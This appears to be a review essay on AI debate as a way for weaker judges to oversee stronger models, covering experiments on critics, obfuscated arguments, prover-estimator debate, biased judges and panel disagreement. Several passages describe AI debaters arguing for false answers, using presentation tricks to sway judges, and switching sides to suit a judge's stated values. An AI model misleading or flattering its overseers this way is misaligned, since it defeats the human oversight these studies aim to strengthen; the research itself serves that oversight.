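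Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure from these trials. In the success, the task was to construct a tree (a branching diagram) of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A subtree is a point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for example, the smallest total is 5, which comes from placing two points directly below the top one, giving subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1.

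Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the task, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and saw that the program would accept an impossible request. The judge had the whole program from the start but was missing a step of reasoning.

In the failure, the critic correctly warned that a program would give the wrong answer when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table that wrongly listed a special instruction for zero in the program, dismissed the objection and reported 99 percent confidence. The critic had supplied the missing knowledge, but the judge never checked it against the program.

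When debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. With Gemini, judges accepted a wrong answer in 18.3 percent of consultancies and 8.3 percent of debates, and they rarely rejected a correct answer in either.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge knew more. When the larger Qwen model judged the transcripts from the successful Qwen pairing, its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge. After debate, it was about 0.84, almost the same as the smaller judge's score. Debate's advantage therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A second consultant did not reliably help the weaker judges, so the critic contributed more than extra text or computing time.

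In the successful pairings, judges who had read the critic's objections scored within 3 points of the critic, so an overseer could have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdicts. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the critic was told it would win by assessing the answer correctly and so had no reason to mislead anyone. If the critic were dishonest, a judge who checks its objections should be safer than one who defers to it, but this experiment did not test that.

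Argument beyond the critic's opening objection added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues repeated the test with only the proposer's answer and that objection. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict as after a full debate on 94 to 99 percent of questions. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Later rounds may be more useful when people debate. Michael and colleagues attributed a quarter of the mistakes in their human debates partly to judges ending the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

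### Checking whether debate will help

Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate. An overseer could do this as follows:

1. Collect questions like those the judge will face, and leave out any whose wording permits more than one answer.
2. Ask the judge and the critic separately whether each proposed answer is correct. If the critic is no better than the judge, debate is unlikely to help.
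3. Show the judge the critic's opening objections, and see whether its verdicts improve.
4. Read the transcripts to see whether the judge tried the counterexamples and reworked the disputed steps, or only repeated what the critic had said.

Suppose 30 of 100 proposed answers are wrong. The judge catches 12 of them and the critic catches 24, and each rejects five correct answers. The critic has found at least 12 errors that the judge missed. If the judge still catches only 12 after reading the objections, the problem is how the judge uses them, and more rounds of debate probably won't fix it.

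The overseer can also test the judge by including some false objections. A judge who accepts them is deferring to the critic, and will do well only while the critic is honest and right. Telling the judge to be more suspicious does not reliably fix this. The judge in the Qwen experiment was originally told to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, and it sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, it did better after consultancy and no worse after debate. Where possible, the overseer should let the judge run the program.

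Leaving out unclear questions matters because an answer key can make a defensible answer look like an error. The researchers reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and an automated check flagged problems in 57 percent of them. The most common problem was wording with more than one reasonable reading. One task asks for a chart of several products' monthly sales, with shading to show how much they vary. The task doesn't specify whether each product needs its own shaded band, but the tests require one for each. A debater drew a single band, the judge accepted it, and the chart failed the tests. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the judge had missed a mistake.

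The story experiments had a similar problem. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the question as completely ambiguous or arguable after about one debate in ten, even though QuALITY marks one answer as correct. The judge had to pick the marked answer, so part of what the judge didn't know in those debates was what the question writer had in mind.

The audit has its own limits. The two conditions come from only five pairings, and they always held or failed together, so nobody knows whether either would be enough alone. Claude Opus classified how the judges had reasoned, and no person checked its labels. The audit also works only on questions with known answers, and a critic who beats the judge on easy questions may not do so on harder ones.

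### When nobody can find the flaw

A critic can tell a judge only what it knows. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate assumes that when Alice divides a false claim into parts, Bob can find a false part. But Alice may be able to divide the claim into parts that neither of them can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, with an example it credits to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes.

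Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that the number itself is prime. Alice and Bob can both quickly run the Miller–Rabin test, which shows that the claim is almost certainly false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

To defend her claim, Alice divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into four parts and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these four statements must be false, but neither player knows which, so Bob has to guess. Alice then divides the part he picks into four, and Bob guesses again. After five rounds, there is about a one in a thousand chance that he has picked the false statement every time. The judge will almost certainly check a small range with no factor in it and conclude that Alice was right.

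Here the judge could settle the question by running the quick test. Most fields have no such test, and Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but no way to prove it. The judge then sees a detailed argument in which every step Bob challenged has held up, and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it. The judge might declare Alice the winner or, if Bob seems equally well informed, call the disagreement reasonable. Either would be a mistake, because Alice's argument contains an error that a better-informed debater could point to.

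Long arguments can have this problem even when everyone is honest. If an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 37 percent chance of being right. Bob could reasonably reject the conclusion while finding every step convincing. But the judge can't reject all long arguments, because some are correct.

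According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in early debate experiments. An earlier protocol avoids them by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large program, that could mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. Debate would then lose its main advantage, which is that the judge has to examine only the part in dispute.

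### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who argues for an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is. Alice's opening reward depends on how much probability he gives it.
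2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims that would establish it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

In the final round, Alice's reward is

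direction × (result − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the result is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose Bob gave a false subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice says "too high", she gains 0.9. If the subclaim turns out to be true, she loses 0.1. Bob loses whatever she gains.

In earlier rounds, the result comes from Bob's own estimates. The protocol uses his probabilities to draw true or false answers for the subclaims, then works out what those answers imply about the claim. This keeps Bob from rejecting a conclusion while accepting everything that supports it. Suppose he gives Alice's claim a probability of 0.1 but gives 0.99 to each of four subclaims that together would establish it. His estimates then imply a probability of at least 0.96 for the claim, so Alice can say that 0.1 is too low and expect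 to gain at least 0.86.

With the large number, Bob can now admit that he doesn't know where the factor is. He gives Alice's original claim almost no chance of being true. He also says that exactly one of her four statements is false, and that each has a 0.75 chance of being true. Alice can't gain from his uncertainty unless she can locate the false statement herself. If she guesses a statement and says "too low", she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

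The protocol protects the judge from some bad arguments but also rejects some good ones. To ensure that an honest Alice can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

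Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose eight of 12 studies support it. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent, even if the errors tend to occur together, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. By contrast, if an argument is a chain of 12 necessary steps, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the chain breaks could be as high as 12 percent, so ρ is 12.

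The difference grows when subclaims have subclaims of their own. After three levels, a factor of 4 becomes 64, while a factor of 12 becomes 1,728. The rewards also rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice who is proved right at the end gains more than she lost in earlier rounds. Alice needs to find only one stable way to make her case, even if there are many unstable ones.

Bob can resist a false argument without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has an estimator strategy that limits what she gains from false answers, on average over many questions, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

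The guarantee has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. And like the original case for debate, the theorems assume that each claim is true or false, so they don't cover disagreements about values.

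Therefore, when Alice loses, her answer may be false, or it may be true but rest on an argument too delicate for the protocol to accept. If she has written a large program and Bob can't find a bug but doubts that it works, the judge can ask her for more tests. With enough tests, the case for the program no longer depends on any single one, so Bob's doubts about a few would not be enough to reject it.

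## Judges with prior beliefs and questions without consensus

Most people who judge a real dispute already have an opinion about it, unlike the judges in the short-story experiments. Suppose Rosa and Tom watch a debate about whether a city should require masks on buses, and neither changes their mind. Rosa opposes the rule because she thinks masks don't stop any virus particles. Tom accepts that they stop some, but thinks a small reduction in illness doesn't justify telling people what to wear. A good debate ought to correct Rosa's false belief, but informed people can defend Tom's view, so talking him out of it wouldn't show that his judgement had improved.

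An overseer who sees only the verdicts can't tell Rosa's case from Tom's, since both heard the other side and kept their opinion. The usual advice for avoiding bias, as given in *Confirmation bias* (2025), is that a debate should ideally have a judge with neutral priors who doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. That makes sense for Rosa's question about virus particles, but a judge with no view on how to weigh health against freedom couldn't decide Tom's.

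### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps people who already hold opinions. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges said whether each claim was true and how confident they were, before and after hearing the arguments.

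In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
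| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics, and that 4.7-point lead could be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate's lead differed between the groups was also inconclusive.

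Before the arguments, the mainstream judges were only slightly more accurate than the sceptics. A judge's general opinion about COVID-19 was a poor guide to whether they knew a particular fact about it, so an overseer who assumed that the sceptics were the ones missing knowledge would often have been wrong.

Consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded 75 percent of the judges who initially disagreed with them, while those arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51 percent. But more of these judges had started out right, so consultants talked 71 judges out of a correct answer and only 62 into one. Having an opposing debater helped prevent this. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies.

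Debate was less impressive at correcting firm mistakes. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70 percent confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42 percent after consultancy, though the difference could be chance. The two-thirds who didn't switch after a debate had heard both sides and seen the citations, but still disagreed with the experts. An overseer without the answer key could easily have thought their view was defensible. But a session lasted only about 11 minutes, so some of these judges may have needed more evidence or time.

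Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the participants' beliefs and backgrounds. These judges were right after 78.5 percent of debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the people they imitated. But they reached the same verdict as the corresponding person only 66 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o without a persona, so an overseer could not use them to find out what would persuade those people.

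### False beliefs about unfamiliar science

People have strong feelings about COVID-19, so Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The next question was more specific, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for some research and gave up. It banned them, but someone who thinks that no such aircraft existed is more likely to believe that the government gave up. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again.

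The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the main result for debate comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Debate changed 19 people's answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

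People who began with the false general belief improved more, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent accuracy, while the others went from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither gain was statistically significant by itself. After the debate, most of those who began with the false belief still gave the wrong answer, and overall accuracy was 57.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

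Another 89 people answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a passenger flight or a test flight. Learning that supersonic airliners existed should help them with this question too, while learning only the answer about the ban should not. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But the method is good for checking whether a judge has learned the missing fact or merely sided with a debater.

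The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers also told some models to hold either the true or the false general belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 held the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent after a consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same false beliefs, rose from 4 to 20 percent after debate.

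Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That would fit the success of debates about texts hidden from the judge. But a model told to hold a false belief is an unusual example of a judge with a prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew most of the facts, since it scored 85 percent without the instruction. The instruction was to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. When it didn't change its mind, it may have given more weight to the first part and kept playing the role.

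The answer key also has weak points, because the researchers wrote the statements and no outside experts checked them. For example, they count as false the general statement that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs, but whether it is false depends on whether a small piece of printed tissue counts as an organ. A participant who accepted the statement may have known as much as the researchers and used a stricter definition.

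### When presentation sways the judge

Judges can also go wrong when they have all the evidence they need. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers changed how one side presented its case to exploit a common bias in human judgement, but kept the facts of the story the same.

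Overall, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. They could help either the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing the innocent suspect. The typical effect may be smaller, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also used only four stories.

Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The difference could come from speaking order or from the stories themselves. Each story always had the same order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

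Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other explanations. Better judges may simply pay more attention to physical evidence, so the attention itself may not improve accuracy. Still, an overseer can easily ask judges which piece of evidence decided their verdict. If a judge can't name one, it is worth showing the same evidence to someone else in a plainer form. This matters even more for questions like Tom's, where there is no known answer to show that the presentation misled a judge.

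### Models that answer neutrally and judge decisively

When informed people are divided on a question, a good judge should be able to say so. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether AI models do. They assembled the No-Consensus Benchmark, about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two possible answers that people disagree about. They then put five models in different roles and measured how often each remained neutral:

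- Answering: the model agrees, disagrees or says that the matter is debatable.
- Scoring: the model reads a short case for each answer and gives each a mark out of ten. Equal marks count as neutral.
- Comparing: the model reads both cases together and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- Judging a debate: two copies of the model argue for three rounds, and a third picks a winner or declares a tie.

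The table gives the percentage of neutral responses, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Scoring | Comparing | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | under 1 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | under 1 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |
| Average | 70 | 39 | 6 | 33 |

All five models were neutral less often after a debate than when they answered directly. An overseer who sees a model give balanced answers to users therefore can't assume it will be balanced as a judge. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

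Debate doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop, though. On average, the models declared a tie after 33 percent of debates but in only 6 percent of direct comparisons. Asking them to compare two cases was apparently enough to make them choose, and judging a full debate may have made some of them more cautious. The instructions for the two roles also differed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the wording.

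The wording of the instructions probably affected the results. When comparing cases, models had to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so picking a winner may have meant only that one case was better written. Equal marks in the scoring role may likewise mean that both cases were well written. The debate judge had to pick the correct answer or declare a tie, which suggests that there usually is a correct answer. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o often took a side even in direct answers if the instructions did not mention a neutral option.

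*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in a court case. An insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and the American judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models about the word's ordinary meaning. The paper objects that asking a model assumes the word has one correct reading and that the model can supply it. The model's reply can then look like a fact about English when it is a choice between the readings the two sides disputed.

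A high rate of ties doesn't show that a model understands the question either. Radharapu and colleagues found that changing the debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Llama 3.1 8B declared the most ties, whichever models were debating. It may have been good at recognising open questions, or it may have tended to declare ties whatever the question. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it contains no settled questions. A judge that would declare a tie on any question, even a settled one such as whether Paris is in France, would get a perfect score for neutrality.

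### Different reasons for having no consensus

The benchmark also groups several kinds of disagreement together. These are its seven categories, each with an example and the most likely reason people differ.

| Category | Example | Why people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Should one patient undergo a procedure that would paralyse them, to save four others from paralysis? | They weigh harms and duties differently |
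| Subjective topics | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | Taste |
| Causal ambiguity | A father is late to collect his son, a neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. Did the father cause the injury? | Partly the meaning of "cause" |
| Linguistic inference | Which of two events better explains how a short story ends? | The story leaves out too much |
| Cultural norms | Is it proper to give gifts with both hands or only the right hand? | The answer depends on the country |
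| Known unknowns | Are there parallel universes? | Nobody has the evidence |
| Controversial questions | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | Different standards of evidence, and in other cases different values |

Only the moral dilemmas clearly fit the definition of reasonable disagreement, though many of the policy questions in the last category probably do too. Parallel universes either exist or they don't, so at least one side is mistaken even if nobody can find out which. Someone who asks about gifts needs to name the country. In the case of the injured boy, a judge could apply Chalmers's test by barring the word "cause" and asking whether the father was to blame, or whether the boy would have been safe if his father had arrived on time.

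The controversial questions include whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. The models tended to answer "no" because the studies had mixed results. That answer is probably overconfident, but a judge who declared a tie could also mislead people, since better trials could settle the question. Saying that the evidence is mixed would be more accurate than either.

The question about Adam and Eve is harder to classify. A historian may treat it as a claim about the past for which there is no good evidence, while a believer may rely on scripture. Fogelin might call this a clash of frameworks. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether the question belongs in the benchmark. They also accept that a model shouldn't be neutral on every question that divides people. Countries have different laws about drinking alcohol, for example, but a model serving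 a particular country may still need to give a definite answer.

The researchers' method of choosing questions can't settle whether a disagreement is reasonable. Four of the datasets recorded how people's answers were divided, and from these the researchers generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70 percent support. But the people who answered had not exchanged evidence or reasons. A 60–40 split could mean that they had different values, that some knew more, or that some had misread the question.

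The neutrality measure also cannot show whether models distinguish missing knowledge from reasonable disagreement. When answering directly, they were neutral on 91 percent of the known unknowns and 65 percent of the medical and similar moral dilemmas. "Debatable" is an acceptable reply to both kinds of question, but it doesn't explain why the question is unsettled. A more useful reply would say that nobody knows whether parallel universes exist, or explain which considerations conflict in the case of the paralysed patients.

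### Debates over subjective questions

Before their study of false beliefs, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried debate on questions without an answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with four models as debaters and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The team first asked each debater for its own view several times, in different words, to compare debates in which it argued for that view with debates in which it argued against it.

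All four models won more often when they argued for their own view, even though another model that compared single arguments rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The advantage therefore did not come from better-written arguments. The researchers take the higher win rate as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They assume that a model arguing against its own view is in effect lying. But a model's view on a moral question comes from its training, and may be no better than the opposite view. If debaters are most persuasive when they argue for what their training favours, a judge who rewards persuasion will favour those views too.

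The judge was also consistent. Each question came up in many debates with different debaters, and the judge chose the same answer about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected from coin flips. The researchers suspect that the judge often relied on its own prior belief, but they didn't ask for its view before the debates. Another plausible explanation is that one side had the better case on most questions. The researchers had dropped 155 of their original 300 questions because at least one model changed its answer after a rewording, and many of the most evenly balanced dilemmas may have been among them.

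They also told debaters about an imaginary judge whose values conflicted with their own, and let them choose which side to defend. The debaters often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge. An overseer who wants to hear the best case against the judge's opinion should therefore assign the sides or hide the judge's opinion from the debaters.

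When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. To check for this, the overseer can repeat the debate with the order reversed. If the winner changes, the first verdict is weak evidence for either answer. The change doesn't show that both answers are defensible, because order can also sway judges on a question with a clear answer.

### Whether judges can tell the two apart

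None of these experiments asked judges what kind of disagreement they were looking at. In the studies of COVID-19 and unfamiliar science, people had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one, and had no way to say that a fact was missing or that both sides had a point. The studies of subjective questions and questions without consensus used only AI judges, so they can't show whether people would recognise a reasonable disagreement. No published debate experiment appears to have mixed the two kinds of question and asked judges to label them.

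The closest test comes from fact-checking. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges a claim and a set of evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail, with three worked examples. On 150 claims where that label was correct, four recent models still chose "supports" or "refutes" 21 to 48 percent of the time. When the instructions only listed the four labels, the models did so on about 60 percent of these claims.

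The models could often detect that the evidence conflicted. Xu asked them separately whether the evidence was seriously divided, and two models gave usable results. Each answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, but rarely for claims on which it had been right to take one. So an overseer may learn more by asking about the state of the evidence in a separate conversation before asking for a verdict.

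An older panel of three models was fairly good at telling the two neutral labels, "conflicting" and "insufficient", apart. It labeled 77 percent of the conflicting cases correctly and only 4 percent of them as insufficient. Of 35 cases with insufficient evidence, it labeled 24 correctly and five as conflicting. In most of its remaining errors, it took a side. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that models can learn to tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

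But conflicting evidence is not the same as reasonable disagreement. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence indicates that they don't in healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. Xu argues that more searching can't help in such cases, because nothing was missing. Yet the conflict disappears once someone specifies which people and which masks the claim is about. Xu also relied on the dataset's labels without checking them independently, and none of the claims was a question of values like Tom's.

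A better experiment could use several versions of one dispute, such as the one about masks on buses. In one version, the debaters disagree about how many infections the rule would prevent, and the judge hasn't seen the trial that would settle it. In another, they agree on the number but disagree about whether it justifies the rule. In a third, the judge has seen the trial and one debater is plainly wrong about it. For each version, the judge would have to say whether one side is right, a fact is missing, or both views are defensible. If a fact is missing, the judge would have to name it, and if both views are defensible, the judge would have to name the values in conflict.

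Using the same topic throughout would stop judges from assuming that every question about freedom is a matter of values and every question about viruses a matter of fact. Including the settled version would reveal judges who avoid taking sides. The researchers could then show the trial to everyone who had said a fact was missing and see whether they now agreed.

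## What disagreement within a panel can and cannot show

A single judge often picks a side on a question that has no single answer, so an overseer might ask several judges instead. A split among them may mean that informed people can disagree on the question, but it may also mean that some of the judges made a mistake, which happens more often than most people would expect.

### How often good advisers split by chance

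Suppose five advisers independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. But all five will be right only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and they will almost never all be wrong. So at least one adviser dissents about 67 percent of the time, even though the question has a correct answer and every adviser is competent.

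| Vote | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80% |

If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 4, as each bridge inspection did, and opposing votes cancel out. A 3–2 vote leaves a margin of one, so the overseer is no better informed than after asking a single adviser. A narrow split is therefore a good reason to be less confident in the majority, but it doesn't show that both answers are defensible.

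Condorcet's jury theorem says that if advisers are independent and better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a visible split becomes almost certain too. They count a split only when each side has at least two votes, since a lone dissenter may just have slipped. With K advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

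1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q)

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is wrong and the chance that at most one is right. For the panel of five, the formula gives about 26 percent. For 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, it gives 61 percent, although their majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time.

Whether splits become more common than correct majorities depends on the advisers' accuracy, p. As the number of advisers, K, grows, the chance of a nearly unanimous vote shrinks roughly like pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ, where q = 1 − p. These rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), or 80 percent accuracy. At or above 80 percent, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80 percent, a large enough panel splits at least as often as its majority is right. The smallest such panel has 14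 advisers at 70 percent accuracy and six at 60 percent.

A question of values can produce the same split votes as a question of fact. If 80 percent of informed doctors would operate on a patient, five of them chosen at random will split as often as five advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time. Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and add that an AI system alone should not decide which questions those are.

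Real panels also depart from the simple model. Suppose the five advisers are always right on the same 60 percent of questions and guess on the rest. Each is still right 80 percent of the time. But the panel now has a dissenter on only 37.5 percent of questions, and its majority is right 80 percent of the time, no more often than a single adviser. An overseer who knew only the advisers' average accuracy would greatly overestimate the majority's accuracy.

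AI advisers may also make the same mistakes, because they often learn from similar data. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, advisers with correlated errors disagreed less often than independent ones. An overseer can therefore compare a panel's rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent advisers. If the panel disagrees less, even after allowing for differences in accuracy and question difficulty, its members probably share errors, and their agreement deserves less trust.

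### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Votes leave out how sure each adviser is. A common way to use that information is to divide uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing itself, such as the next roll of a fair die. For a panel of N members, the standard formula is

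H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + I(Y; M)

Here pᵢ is member i's probabilities for the possible answers, and p̄ is the panel's average. H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is 50–50. The first term on the right is the members' average uncertainty, which counts as aleatoric. The second term, called mutual information, counts as epistemic. It measures how much the answer Y depends on which member M you ask, and it is zero when all the members give the same probabilities.

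Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, each give a probability that a treatment is the right choice for a patient.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, when only Ben has read that the patient is allergic | 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | Missing knowledge |
| Surgery, when both know everything relevant but weigh the risks differently | 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | Reasonable disagreement |
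| A new drug, when neither has seen the blood test that would settle it | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | Missing knowledge |

The first two cases have the same probabilities, but reading the chart would end only the first disagreement. No calculation based on these probabilities alone could tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies in the doctors' reasons. In the third case, a blood test would settle the question, but all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric because the doctors lack the same fact and so agree with each other.

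Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, make a similar objection to using the formula in content moderation, where people or AI systems decide which online comments to remove. A split over a comment can come from competing values, but also from missing context, the wording of the instructions or random variation. They also cite evidence that estimates of the formula's two parts tend to rise and fall together, so it may not separate the two things it is meant to measure.

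### Comparing reasons as well as votes

An obvious remedy is to look at the reasons. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose a method that does this automatically:

1. Five copies of one model read a comment. Each has instructions to focus on something different: harm, context, the community's norms, free expression or the law.
2. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove the comment, and writes down its reasons.
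3. Software turns each set of reasons into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how similar the reasons are in each of the ten pairs.
4. The system sorts the comment into one of four states, according to whether the reasons are similar on average and whether enough of the copies agree on the decision.

In "convergent" states the reasons are similar, and in "divergent" states they are not. The table shows what the system does by default in each state and how much human annotators disagreed about the same comments in two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

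| State | Default action | Human disagreement, 600 comments | Human disagreement, 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Accept the decision | 0.638 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations | 0.351 | 0.34 |
| Divergent disagreement | Look for more context or hold another round | 0.751 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Refer the comment to people | 0.782 | 0.81 |

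Copies that give different reasons may have understood the comment differently, so context could help. Copies that give similar reasons but reach different decisions seem to have understood it the same way and weighed the considerations differently, so a person should decide. Other rules can override these defaults. For example, the system would send a high-risk comment to people even if all five copies agreed.

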